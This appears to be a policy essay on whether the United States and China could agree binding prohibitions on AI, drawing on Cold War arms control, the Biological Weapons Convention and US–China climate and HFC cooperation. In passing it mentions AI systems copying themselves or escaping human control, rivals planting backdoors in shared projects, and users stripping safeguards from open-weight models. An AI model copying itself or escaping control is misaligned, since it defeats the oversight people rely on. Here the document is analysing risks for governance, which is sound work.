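- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions develop separately, where states deploy it, and how quickly they could convert one version into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
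- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Long-range rockets do little except carry warheads and launch spacecraft, whereas aircraft have many uses.

When a technology is hard to distinguish, the other side needs closer inspection to detect cheating. When it is highly integrated, inspectors are likely to learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. Counting their results gives the following pattern:

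| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Agreements in 2 of 2 cases | Agreements in 16 of 16 cases, though 3 only had limits imposed on defeated powers |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements in 3 of 6 cases | The dead zone: an agreement in 1 of 5 cases |

The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves and counted agreements that restricted only some uses of a technology. Technologies that moved from one group to another are better evidence. In the mid-1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. Once the missiles had moved into silos, the United States could tell them apart from space rockets and stopped demanding inspections. With satellites, peaceful and hostile uses became harder to tell apart. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that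 could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and repeated talks on banning anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement.

AI is a difficult case on both features, because a system's purpose may be visible only in its code, and armies and companies use AI for many things. Vaynman and Volpe expect the problem to remain even when governments understand AI's effects better.

One proposal is for states to limit what others do with AI rather than what AI they possess. Actions have visible effects, but a government can respond only after the damage is done. This approach could help against AI agents that disrupt power grids, but it would do little about autonomous weapons, since a strike may look the same whether or not a human approved it.

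The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe consider it flawed for that reason and count it as support for their theory. But it also weakens the theory as an explanation for the absence of AI red lines, because rivals signed a binding prohibition on something they could not monitor. AI's place in the dead zone therefore explains the lack of a *verified* ban much better than the lack of any ban at all.

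### Which AI safety work rivals could share

Some work on AI safety would be much riskier to share than other work. Bucknall and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and a researcher from CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call, propose four questions about any joint project:

1. Would it advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide?
2. Would it improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own?
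3. Would it expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies or infrastructure?
4. Would it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system)?

They conclude that researching verification and writing shared protocols carry the least risk. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used would probably not make any model more capable. A rival that helped design the method might leave in a flaw so that it could fake compliance later, but developers could publish the design and pay outsiders to find such flaws. Protocols largely record what both sides already know. They could cover how to define and report an AI incident, although governments may try to write standards that favour their own companies.

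Rivals would find it harder to cooperate on shared infrastructure and joint model evaluations. A rival could use a shared computing cluster to build dangerous systems. Evaluations can also reveal how to make a model perform better. For example, language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", so a good testing technique may be valuable to a competitor.

These are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues do not measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. The judgements also concern joint research, which is much easier to achieve than joint restraint. Two governments could develop an excellent way to measure computing power together and never agree on how much to prohibit. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, and this has not produced a ban.

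### What official documents have in common

To bind themselves, rival governments also need to be worried about the same things. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for shared concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and graded how far the two countries agreed.

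| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; systems nobody can explain | Testing and evaluation; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; legal liability |

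Agreement was strongest on ordinary product safety, which each country can largely handle alone. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to most red lines, was moderate overall but varied widely by topic. It was fairly strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chinese documents gave little recognition to AI persuasion as a dangerous capability. They expressed some concern about systems that copy themselves or escape human control, but American documents discussed this far more.

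The study usefully records what officials and companies had written by April 2024, mostly since the start of 2023, but it is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently they classified passages. Still, the idea of shared interests survived the change of administration. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

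Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for national security risks and how to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other non-state actors. They recommend leaving commercial product safety to standards bodies.

### A test case: AI and bioterrorism

Suppose the two governments considered banning the release of AI models that would give terrorists substantial help in building a biological weapon. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, describe how someone could adapt a language model for biochemistry, use it to invent a pathogen, and release it. An epidemic could spread to both countries, and neither can prevent the attack by controlling only its own companies. The ban would also take away little of military value, since both countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty.

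Terrorists need only one unsafe model, so each country's safeguards are worth much more if the other's work too. Let *c* be the cost of a government's safeguards and *D* the damage that it avoids if both countries have them. A government that complies bears *c* either way, but avoids *D* only if the other complies too. This is still an assurance game, in which each government should comply if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than *c*/*D*. With invented values of 1 for *c* and 50 for *D*, that threshold is only 2%.

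Detecting violations would be easier than for most AI bans. Each government could test the other country's public models by asking them dangerous questions. It could not test models that companies kept private, but terrorists could not use those either unless they stole them. Both countries have expressed concern about such theft in their documents. Deciding what counts as forbidden help would be harder, because vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same biology.

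Joint testing would do poorly on the four questions from Bucknall and colleagues. It might not advance AI much in general, but a thorough test contains sensitive information about weapons. Techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities could also help the rival, and access to an unreleased model would give the rival a chance to steal or tamper with it. The governments would do better to agree on a threshold and a procedure, then each run their own tests in secret. The project would then be mainly a shared protocol, one of the safer kinds of cooperation.

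They would still have to agree on what to measure. Biden's order focused on how much AI would add to what someone could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss any named poison might pass a test like the think tank's but still help a skilled person who avoids the name.

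The most serious difficulty is probably open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Users can remove their safeguards, so an effective ban might have to stop companies from releasing their best models this way. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that leading Chinese developers are committed to open release, while most American frontier companies openly release only weaker models. China could therefore lose considerably more from the ban. If its *c* were 30 instead of 1, the confidence it needed would rise from 2% to 60%, and Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that the ban was meant to hurt their companies.

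### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that a rival can use talks to pursue other goals. Beijing might offer a dialogue on AI safety in exchange for advanced chips, or Washington might use one to find out what Chinese laboratories can do. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping some subjects off the agenda. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Washington's September 2026 proposal for an AI incident channel left out chip export controls. Limiting what technical experts may share would also make espionage less likely, but it might keep the experts from learning enough to design a ban.

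Another objection is that governments tend to cut off talks when they need them most. China suspended several dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. This is a good reason not to rely on dialogue alone, but also a reason to want treaties, which are usually harder to abandon than a series of meetings.

A harder objection to answer is that two countries can share a goal without sharing an interest in a binding text. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged substantial risks from deliberate misuse of AI and from loss of control (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). Three years later neither had accepted a treaty on these risks. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump,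 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switches the system on. Negotiators drafting a treaty would have to choose a meaning, and the two governments might find that they had understood the agreement differently.

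Many dangerous uses of AI are also useful to governments. Werbach doubts that either country would give up the ability to find unknown software flaws for cyberattacks or to use persuasive AI to recruit spies. Both may want to keep these abilities while denying them to terrorists, much as nuclear powers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without giving up their own. But a red line would have to bind the states that signed it. Brundage and Werner, who favour a deal, accept that the two countries' interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. They see the clearest overlap in preventing the worst outcomes, such as human extinction.

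### Where its predictions differ

According to the security-dilemma account, whether rivals can agree to a ban depends mainly on how much a government would lose if it complied alone. On the overlap view, it also depends on how much each government needs the other to comply. A ban on AI systems that pose as human should succeed early under the security-dilemma account, because it would take almost no military advantage from anyone. But a government can get most of the benefit by banning such systems at home, so on the overlap view it has little reason to negotiate a treaty. On this view, rivals should agree first on dangers that cross borders, such as terrorism and accidental nuclear war, even when the subject is militarily sensitive.

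The two views also differ on when to expect agreements. If mistrust is the main problem, agreements should follow better relations, but if governments mainly need a shared danger, a frightening accident could produce an agreement while relations were still terrible. The overlap view also leaves room for the leading country to help its rival with safety, as the United States did with permissive action links. An American offer to show Chinese laboratories how to prevent AI systems from copying themselves would be similar, and a government preoccupied with relative gains would be unlikely to make it.

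Overlapping interests can also work against a red line. Werbach notes that both governments use or want to expand facial recognition, and suggests that they might cooperate to resist limits on how states use AI. In that case, better relations between Washington and Beijing would make a ban on mass surveillance less likely, contrary to what the security-dilemma account implies.

A fair test of this view has to identify the shared interest beforehand, because otherwise any success or failure can be explained afterward by saying that interests did or did not overlap. The documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied offer one way to do this, and they suggest that AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons are a better prospect for a prohibition than self-copying systems or mass persuasion. If the two governments discuss that danger for years, agree on how to test for it and still refuse to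 write down a prohibition, their common fear will have done less to bind them than proponents of this view expect.

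## US–Soviet arms control during the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, armed opposite sides in other countries' wars, and nearly went to war over Cuba in 1962. They still accepted binding prohibitions on nuclear tests above ground, biological weapons, nationwide missile defences and a whole class of missiles, so intense rivalry does not always prevent a ban. But they also failed to put the atomic bomb under international control, end underground nuclear tests, or ban missiles with several warheads. These failures resemble the AI case more closely than the successes do.

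### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control nuclear raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would eliminate its own bombs once the authority could prevent any other state from building one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Baruch also wanted violations to carry fixed penalties that no country could veto (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*).

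The Soviet Union wanted the ban on atomic weapons to come first, which would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether Stalin was building a bomb. He had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Under Baruch's sequence, inspectors would have gone through Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents on the talks from Stalin's files. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it left out international control. Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent inspection bodies, but within the system of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while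 the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up America's. The first remark suggests that no plan would have worked, while the second suggests that Stalin was acting like a player in an assurance game who wouldn't disarm because he expected the other side to keep its weapons. The documents do not show whether Stalin's own wish to keep the bomb or his expectation about Truman mattered more.

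*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Several treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Chinese strategists who fear a freeze on AI at today's levels make much the same objection.

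### One test ban failed and another succeeded

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). In 1954 fallout from a 15-megaton American test reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. Protests against testing grew around the world. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three governments stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban on all tests.

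Small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The two sides never agreed on how many visits to allow:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 20 a year | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 a year | None, with each country relying on its own instruments |
| End of 1962 and early 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

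The figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. But in the late 1950s US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which would inflate any quota calculated this way. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the American data. The work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error.

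By 1963 the gap had shrunk to as little as two inspection visits a year, but it is doubtful that more bargaining would have closed it. Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position", a danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasise in their theory of arms control. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country needed to test in all environments to achieve or keep nuclear superiority. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a treaty, so Kennedy might have lost the vote even if the Soviets had accepted his number of inspections.

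A ban that left out underground tests avoided most of the dispute over inspections, because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water or in space without sending inspectors. The United States had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected it until 2 July 1963, when he said it would avoid the problem of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and in June Kennedy had given a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

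The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty constrained its signatories little, since they could keep testing underground. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that the White House meet their demands for further testing and better monitoring. The US State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development, though it set a precedent for later agreements.

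The treaty also served both governments' aims against China. Kennedy hoped it would hinder China's efforts to build a bomb, and his envoy in Moscow thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing. China refused to sign and exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964.

Governments did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996. By then the Cold War was over and instruments could detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, but Senate Republicans still blocked US ratification. Rivalry with Moscow and poor seismology had been the usual explanations for the failure to agree on a full ban in the 1960s, so domestic opposition probably mattered more in that decade than those explanations allow.

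### The missile agreements of 1972 and the weapon they left out

On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, prohibited nationwide defences against ballistic missiles and allowed each country two local sites, later reduced to one. It also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based defences, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

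The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) lists 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950.

Both agreements relied on *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other equipment a state can use to observe another without entering its territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately conceal weapons. Missile silos are large and cannot move, so satellites could count them. The United States proposed banning mobile land-based missiles, which are much harder to count, but withdrew the proposal after the Soviet Union objected.

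Prohibiting a defence made sense because each country's security depended on being able to destroy the other after suffering an attack. If one built missile defences, the other would want more missiles to get through them. National security adviser Henry Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons, according to the National Security Archive. The Vietnam War had also left Americans with little desire for an expensive arms race, and in 1969 the Senate had come within one vote of prohibiting the main American missile-defence system.

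As the Vietnam War escalated before the 1972 Moscow summit, Nixon repeatedly considered sacrificing the SALT I agreements to avoid humiliation in Vietnam, but he signed them. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reconstructs these decisions from American records.

The agreements did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to release several warheads at different targets. The United States had begun testing them in August 1968, well before the Soviet Union. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed that both countries stop where they were and ban MIRVs and missile defences together. He warned that if some weapons were left unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to present the idea to the Soviets.

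In April 1970 the two sides made offers that each knew the other would dislike:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing MIRVs | Banned | Allowed |
| Producing them | Allowed | Banned |
| Deploying them | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the other side's territory | Required | None |

The Americans had nearly finished testing and could have kept building MIRVs, while the Soviets could have used the tests to catch up. Kieninger finds that the White House added the inspections to ensure Moscow would refuse. A presidential advisory committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers believed the United States could safely monitor a MIRV ban without the inspections.

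Michael Krepon reaches a similar conclusion in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). He notes that the American conditions also included dismantling early-warning radars. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were smart to suggest "banning something you don't have and we already do".

Some of the mistrust was genuine. The Joint Chiefs objected that a halt to testing would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. It is also unclear whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze, since its negotiators did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks. But the main American motive was to keep an advantage, and the White House used fear of cheating as a respectable reason to refuse. A government that now rejects an AI agreement as unverifiable may likewise be right about verification but have a different reason for refusing.

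The US advantage in MIRVs did not last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In December 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

### A prohibition without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Washington could accept it easily because Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to set up a large biological programme, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

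The Soviets continued that biological weapons programme for nearly two decades in breach of the treaty. It included five military facilities, as well as nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the health and agriculture ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposedly civilian drug company called Biopreparat (Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*). Some estimates put the workforce at more than 40,000. Western governments learned the programme's full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

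The convention had no inspectors who might have caught this, although it is hard to say how much they would have found in a drug factory. In the late 1960s the United States also ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose findings the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises, think the campaign may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme.

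The Soviet Union's violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a real precedent for Americans who expect China to cheat on an AI treaty. The two governments also disagreed about what they were giving up. The United States already had nuclear weapons and thought it could do without biological ones, but the Soviet Union saw new possibilities in techniques for altering DNA. A ban that seems to require little sacrifice when governments sign it can require much more as the technology improves, and AI is improving much faster than biology did in the 1970s.

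### The INF Treaty

On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which prohibited ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty was the first agreement to reduce nuclear arsenals rather than cap them.

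The INF Treaty was also the first to rely heavily on visits to the other side's territory. It allowed five kinds of on-site inspection, and inspectors made more than 230 visits in the first year (*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). An American and a Soviet officer signed the report together when the last of 654 Soviet SS-20 missiles was destroyed in May 1991 (cover photograph, Harahan, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, 2019).

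The Soviet leadership became willing to accept intrusive inspection in the 1980s, although missiles were no easier to count than in the 1960s, when Khrushchev refused more than three inspections. Gorbachev agreed to such inspection in principle at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, and in February 1987 he offered to reach an agreement on intermediate-range missiles separately from other disputes. The US Senate approved the resulting treaty by 93 votes to 5.

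The inspections ended in May 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned missile.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Five conditions seem to have helped: the two sides were roughly level, the ban took away little of military value, outsiders could observe compliance, a recent scare had made the danger vivid, and the agreement had support at home. The cases met them as follows:

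| | Rough parity | Low military value | Observable from outside | Recent scare | Domestic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed:** Limited Test Ban | Partly | Yes, because tests continued underground | Yes | Yes, Cuba and fallout | Yes |
| **Agreed:** SALT I and ABM Treaty | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Agreed:** Biological Weapons Convention | Unclear | Only in Washington's view | No | No | Yes |
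| **Agreed:** INF Treaty | Yes, in nuclear forces overall | Partly, because other weapons could reach the same targets | Partly, with inspectors for the rest | Yes, fear of nuclear war in the early 1980s | Yes |
| **Failed:** Baruch Plan | No | No | No | Yes, Hiroshima | Faded |
| **Failed:** comprehensive test ban | Partly | No | Not for small underground tests | Yes, Cuba and fallout | Divided |
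| **Failed:** MIRV ban | No | No | Tests yes, deployed warheads no | No | Congress yes, White House and Pentagon no |

The failed and successful bans differed most clearly in the military value of what they prohibited. Each failed ban would have taken away something that at least one government badly wanted, while the successful ones mostly left both sides with other ways to do the same job. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits this pattern because it mainly restricted other countries.

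A scare was the least reliable condition for agreement. The Baruch Plan failed despite Hiroshima, and no comparable shock preceded the missile agreements of 1972. But a scare may still affect timing. Without the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev might have gone on rejecting the limited test ban for years.

Seven cases are too few to measure how much each condition contributed, and the conditions affect one another. For example, the Joint Chiefs supported the limited test ban partly because it required them to give up little, so domestic support was not an independent cause. Parity is also a matter of judgement. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy under the INF Treaty, but neither country expected the cuts to leave it at the other's mercy.

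### How AI scores

A limit on frontier AI and a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons do very differently on this list:

| | Limit on frontier AI | Ban on AI launch decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Rough parity** | Close, but the United States is ahead and wants to stay there | Less important, because the ban would hardly change the balance of power |
| **Low military value** | No | Probably |
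| **Observable from outside** | Data centres yes, the work inside them mostly no | No |
| **Recent scare** | Yes for some executives, but Trump called the alarm a hoax | No |
| **Domestic support** | The public favours regulation in both countries, but the White House resists it | No obvious lobby against it |

Frontier AI looks most like MIRVs, because the leader has a technical advantage, expects to benefit from it and may be underestimating how fast its rival will catch up. The United States had a few years' head start with MIRVs, but its lead in AI may be only a few months.

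Timing also made MIRVs hard to ban. Satellites and radar could observe missile tests, but nobody could count the warheads inside a finished missile without opening it. Governments therefore had to agree on a ban before either side had tested MIRVs enough to deploy them, when the leading side most wanted to continue. AI may present a similar problem. Satellites can see the data centre used for a huge training run, but a finished model fits on ordinary storage devices, so a ban on developing a dangerous capability would probably be easier to verify than a later ban on possessing it.

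The launch ban scores better because neither country would give up much by accepting it, and in 2024 both governments endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Verifying it would be very difficult, since the software would sit inside some of the most secret systems either country has. The Biological Weapons Convention is also hard to verify, but governments would have less reason to cheat on a launch ban, because secretly letting an AI system launch missiles mainly endangers the government that does it, while a secret stock of germs gives its owner a weapon.

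However, a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them. China, which has the smaller arsenal, might want one more than the United States would. If so, the ban would have more military value than it appears to.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit and could order their own laboratories to stop work. Private companies build frontier AI, and they have investors, customers and lobbyists. Kennedy had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs and win over the Senate. An American president who wanted to limit AI would also face companies whose value depends on making it more capable. However, some of those companies have asked for limits, which the weapons laboratories rarely did.

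AI also has enormous civilian value. A cap on the most capable models could slow work in medicine and banking, whereas the end of US and Soviet nuclear testing in the atmosphere did not. The nuclear comparison works better the more narrowly an AI prohibition targets a particular harmful use.

Verification is the most disputed difference. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Researchers are trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

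Some researchers want to inspect computer chips instead, because chips are physical and could be tracked much as inspectors track uranium. One work in Hatz's review argues that this could make the task no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before. Another, which also broadly favours controlling chips, warns that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that publishing a trained model has no close nuclear parallel.

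The effort needed to verify an agreement depends on how hard a government would try to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade inspection, because the gains could look very large. That assumption is sensible for superintelligence but far too pessimistic for a ban on chatbots that pose as human. Inspection rights can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

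The United States and China also don't share an understanding of the danger. After 1945 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas experts and officials still disagree about what advanced AI might do. That makes the failure of the Baruch Plan more discouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on it even though the danger was undisputed.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, partly because it shows which policies are unlikely to transfer. That seems right for policies that failed during the Cold War, but copying a successful treaty is riskier.

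### Two ways to read the record

The successes show that rivalry alone is not enough to prevent binding prohibitions. The two governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and they signed the ABM Treaty while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

The failures support a narrower explanation, that rivals struggled to ban a weapon when one of them was ahead in it, valued it highly and could not easily be monitored. Some of these conditions applied to the Baruch Plan, MIRVs and, to a lesser extent, underground testing, and all of them apply to a limit on frontier AI. By this standard, the absence of such a limit in December 2026 is unsurprising, and rivalry probably contributed a lot to it.

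The same standard makes the lack of a binding ban on AI launch decisions harder to explain. Such a ban would require both countries to give up little, as the limited test ban did, and the superpowers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of verifying compliance. Rivalry may still have prevented a treaty by making leaders reluctant to negotiate at all, and the Cold War offers some support for this. Talks on a test ban lost momentum after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane in 1960, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT in 1968. In both cases, though, the governments resumed talks and reached an agreement within four years.

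Efforts to ban nuclear tests took eight years to produce even a limited treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and SALT I took two and a half. By comparison, the campaigners for AI red lines gave governments only fifteen months. But once Kennedy and Khrushchev had settled for a limited ban, their negotiators finished the treaty in less than a month. A shortage of time is therefore a better excuse for the lack of a limit on frontier AI than for the lack of a short treaty on nuclear launch decisions.

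## US–China agreements on climate, HFCs and fentanyl

The Cold War record comes from two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, that traded little with each other. The United States and China trade heavily, and their dispute over Taiwan can upset any negotiation between them. Their dealings on three problems outside AI show how well they cooperate while competing. In 2021 and 2022, when relations were very poor, both ratified a treaty limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases widely used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Their arrangements on climate change and on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, were looser, and Beijing suspended both in August 2022.

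### Parallel promises on climate

For years the United States and China each had a reason to wait for the other to limit its emissions. American senators opposed climate treaties that exempted developing countries from limits, and China, which counted as one, would not accept limits that might slow its growth. On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced separate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising around 2030.

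The joint announcement was a political commitment, but it probably helped to produce a treaty, the Paris Agreement, by showing other governments that the two largest emitters would both take part. Negotiators completed the agreement in December 2015. It obliges its members to set their own targets and report on progress, but not to meet the targets. Obama and Xi formally brought their countries into the agreement on the same day in September 2016, and it entered into force two months later.

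In their Glasgow declaration of November 2021, the two governments promised to set up a joint working group and do more to cut methane emissions, and China said it would write a national methane plan. On 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days later, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate and illegal drugs. This is an example of *issue linkage*, in which cooperation on one problem is made to depend on what happens in another.

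The climate talks resumed after Xi met President Joe Biden in Bali that November. A year later, in the Sunnylands statement, the two countries revived the working group, supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and said their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. China had published its methane plan a week earlier. In September 2025 it announced a 2035 target covering all greenhouse gases, even though the United States was by then leaving the Paris Agreement. Beijing evidently had its own reasons for these steps, so the joint statements may have recorded Chinese decisions more than they caused them.

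Little of this cooperation was left by 2026. The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January, and Trump ordered the country out of the underlying UN climate convention the same month. When he met Xi in Beijing in May, the White House said Xi was interested in buying more American oil, according to Fox News (2026).

The quarrel over Taiwan stopped the climate talks for about three months. Changes of US president did far more damage, and those changes had more to do with American politics than with the rivalry, although Trump complained that the Paris Agreement favoured China.

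### How China came to accept limits on HFCs

HFCs replaced refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. They do not deplete ozone, but they trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, which is common in car air conditioners, warms the climate as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Every year from 2009, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. By 2013 more than 110 other countries had agreed, but China, India and Brazil had not. Chinese delegates said HFCs were a climate problem and belonged in the UN climate talks.

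*China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart, 2013) points instead to commercial and bureaucratic interests. China's state-owned chemical companies had invested heavily in HFCs after agreeing to give up the previous generation of refrigerants, and the investment was becoming profitable. At Sinochem Lantian, which dominated the Chinese market for HFC-134a, profits from that gas and other substitutes rose 48% between 2010 and 2011. Its new factories could not switch to another product. The environment ministry, which led China's delegation to the Montreal Protocol, was too weak to overrule the industry. The planning commission could have done so, but it handled the UN climate talks and did not want to negotiate in a forum where another ministry was in charge.

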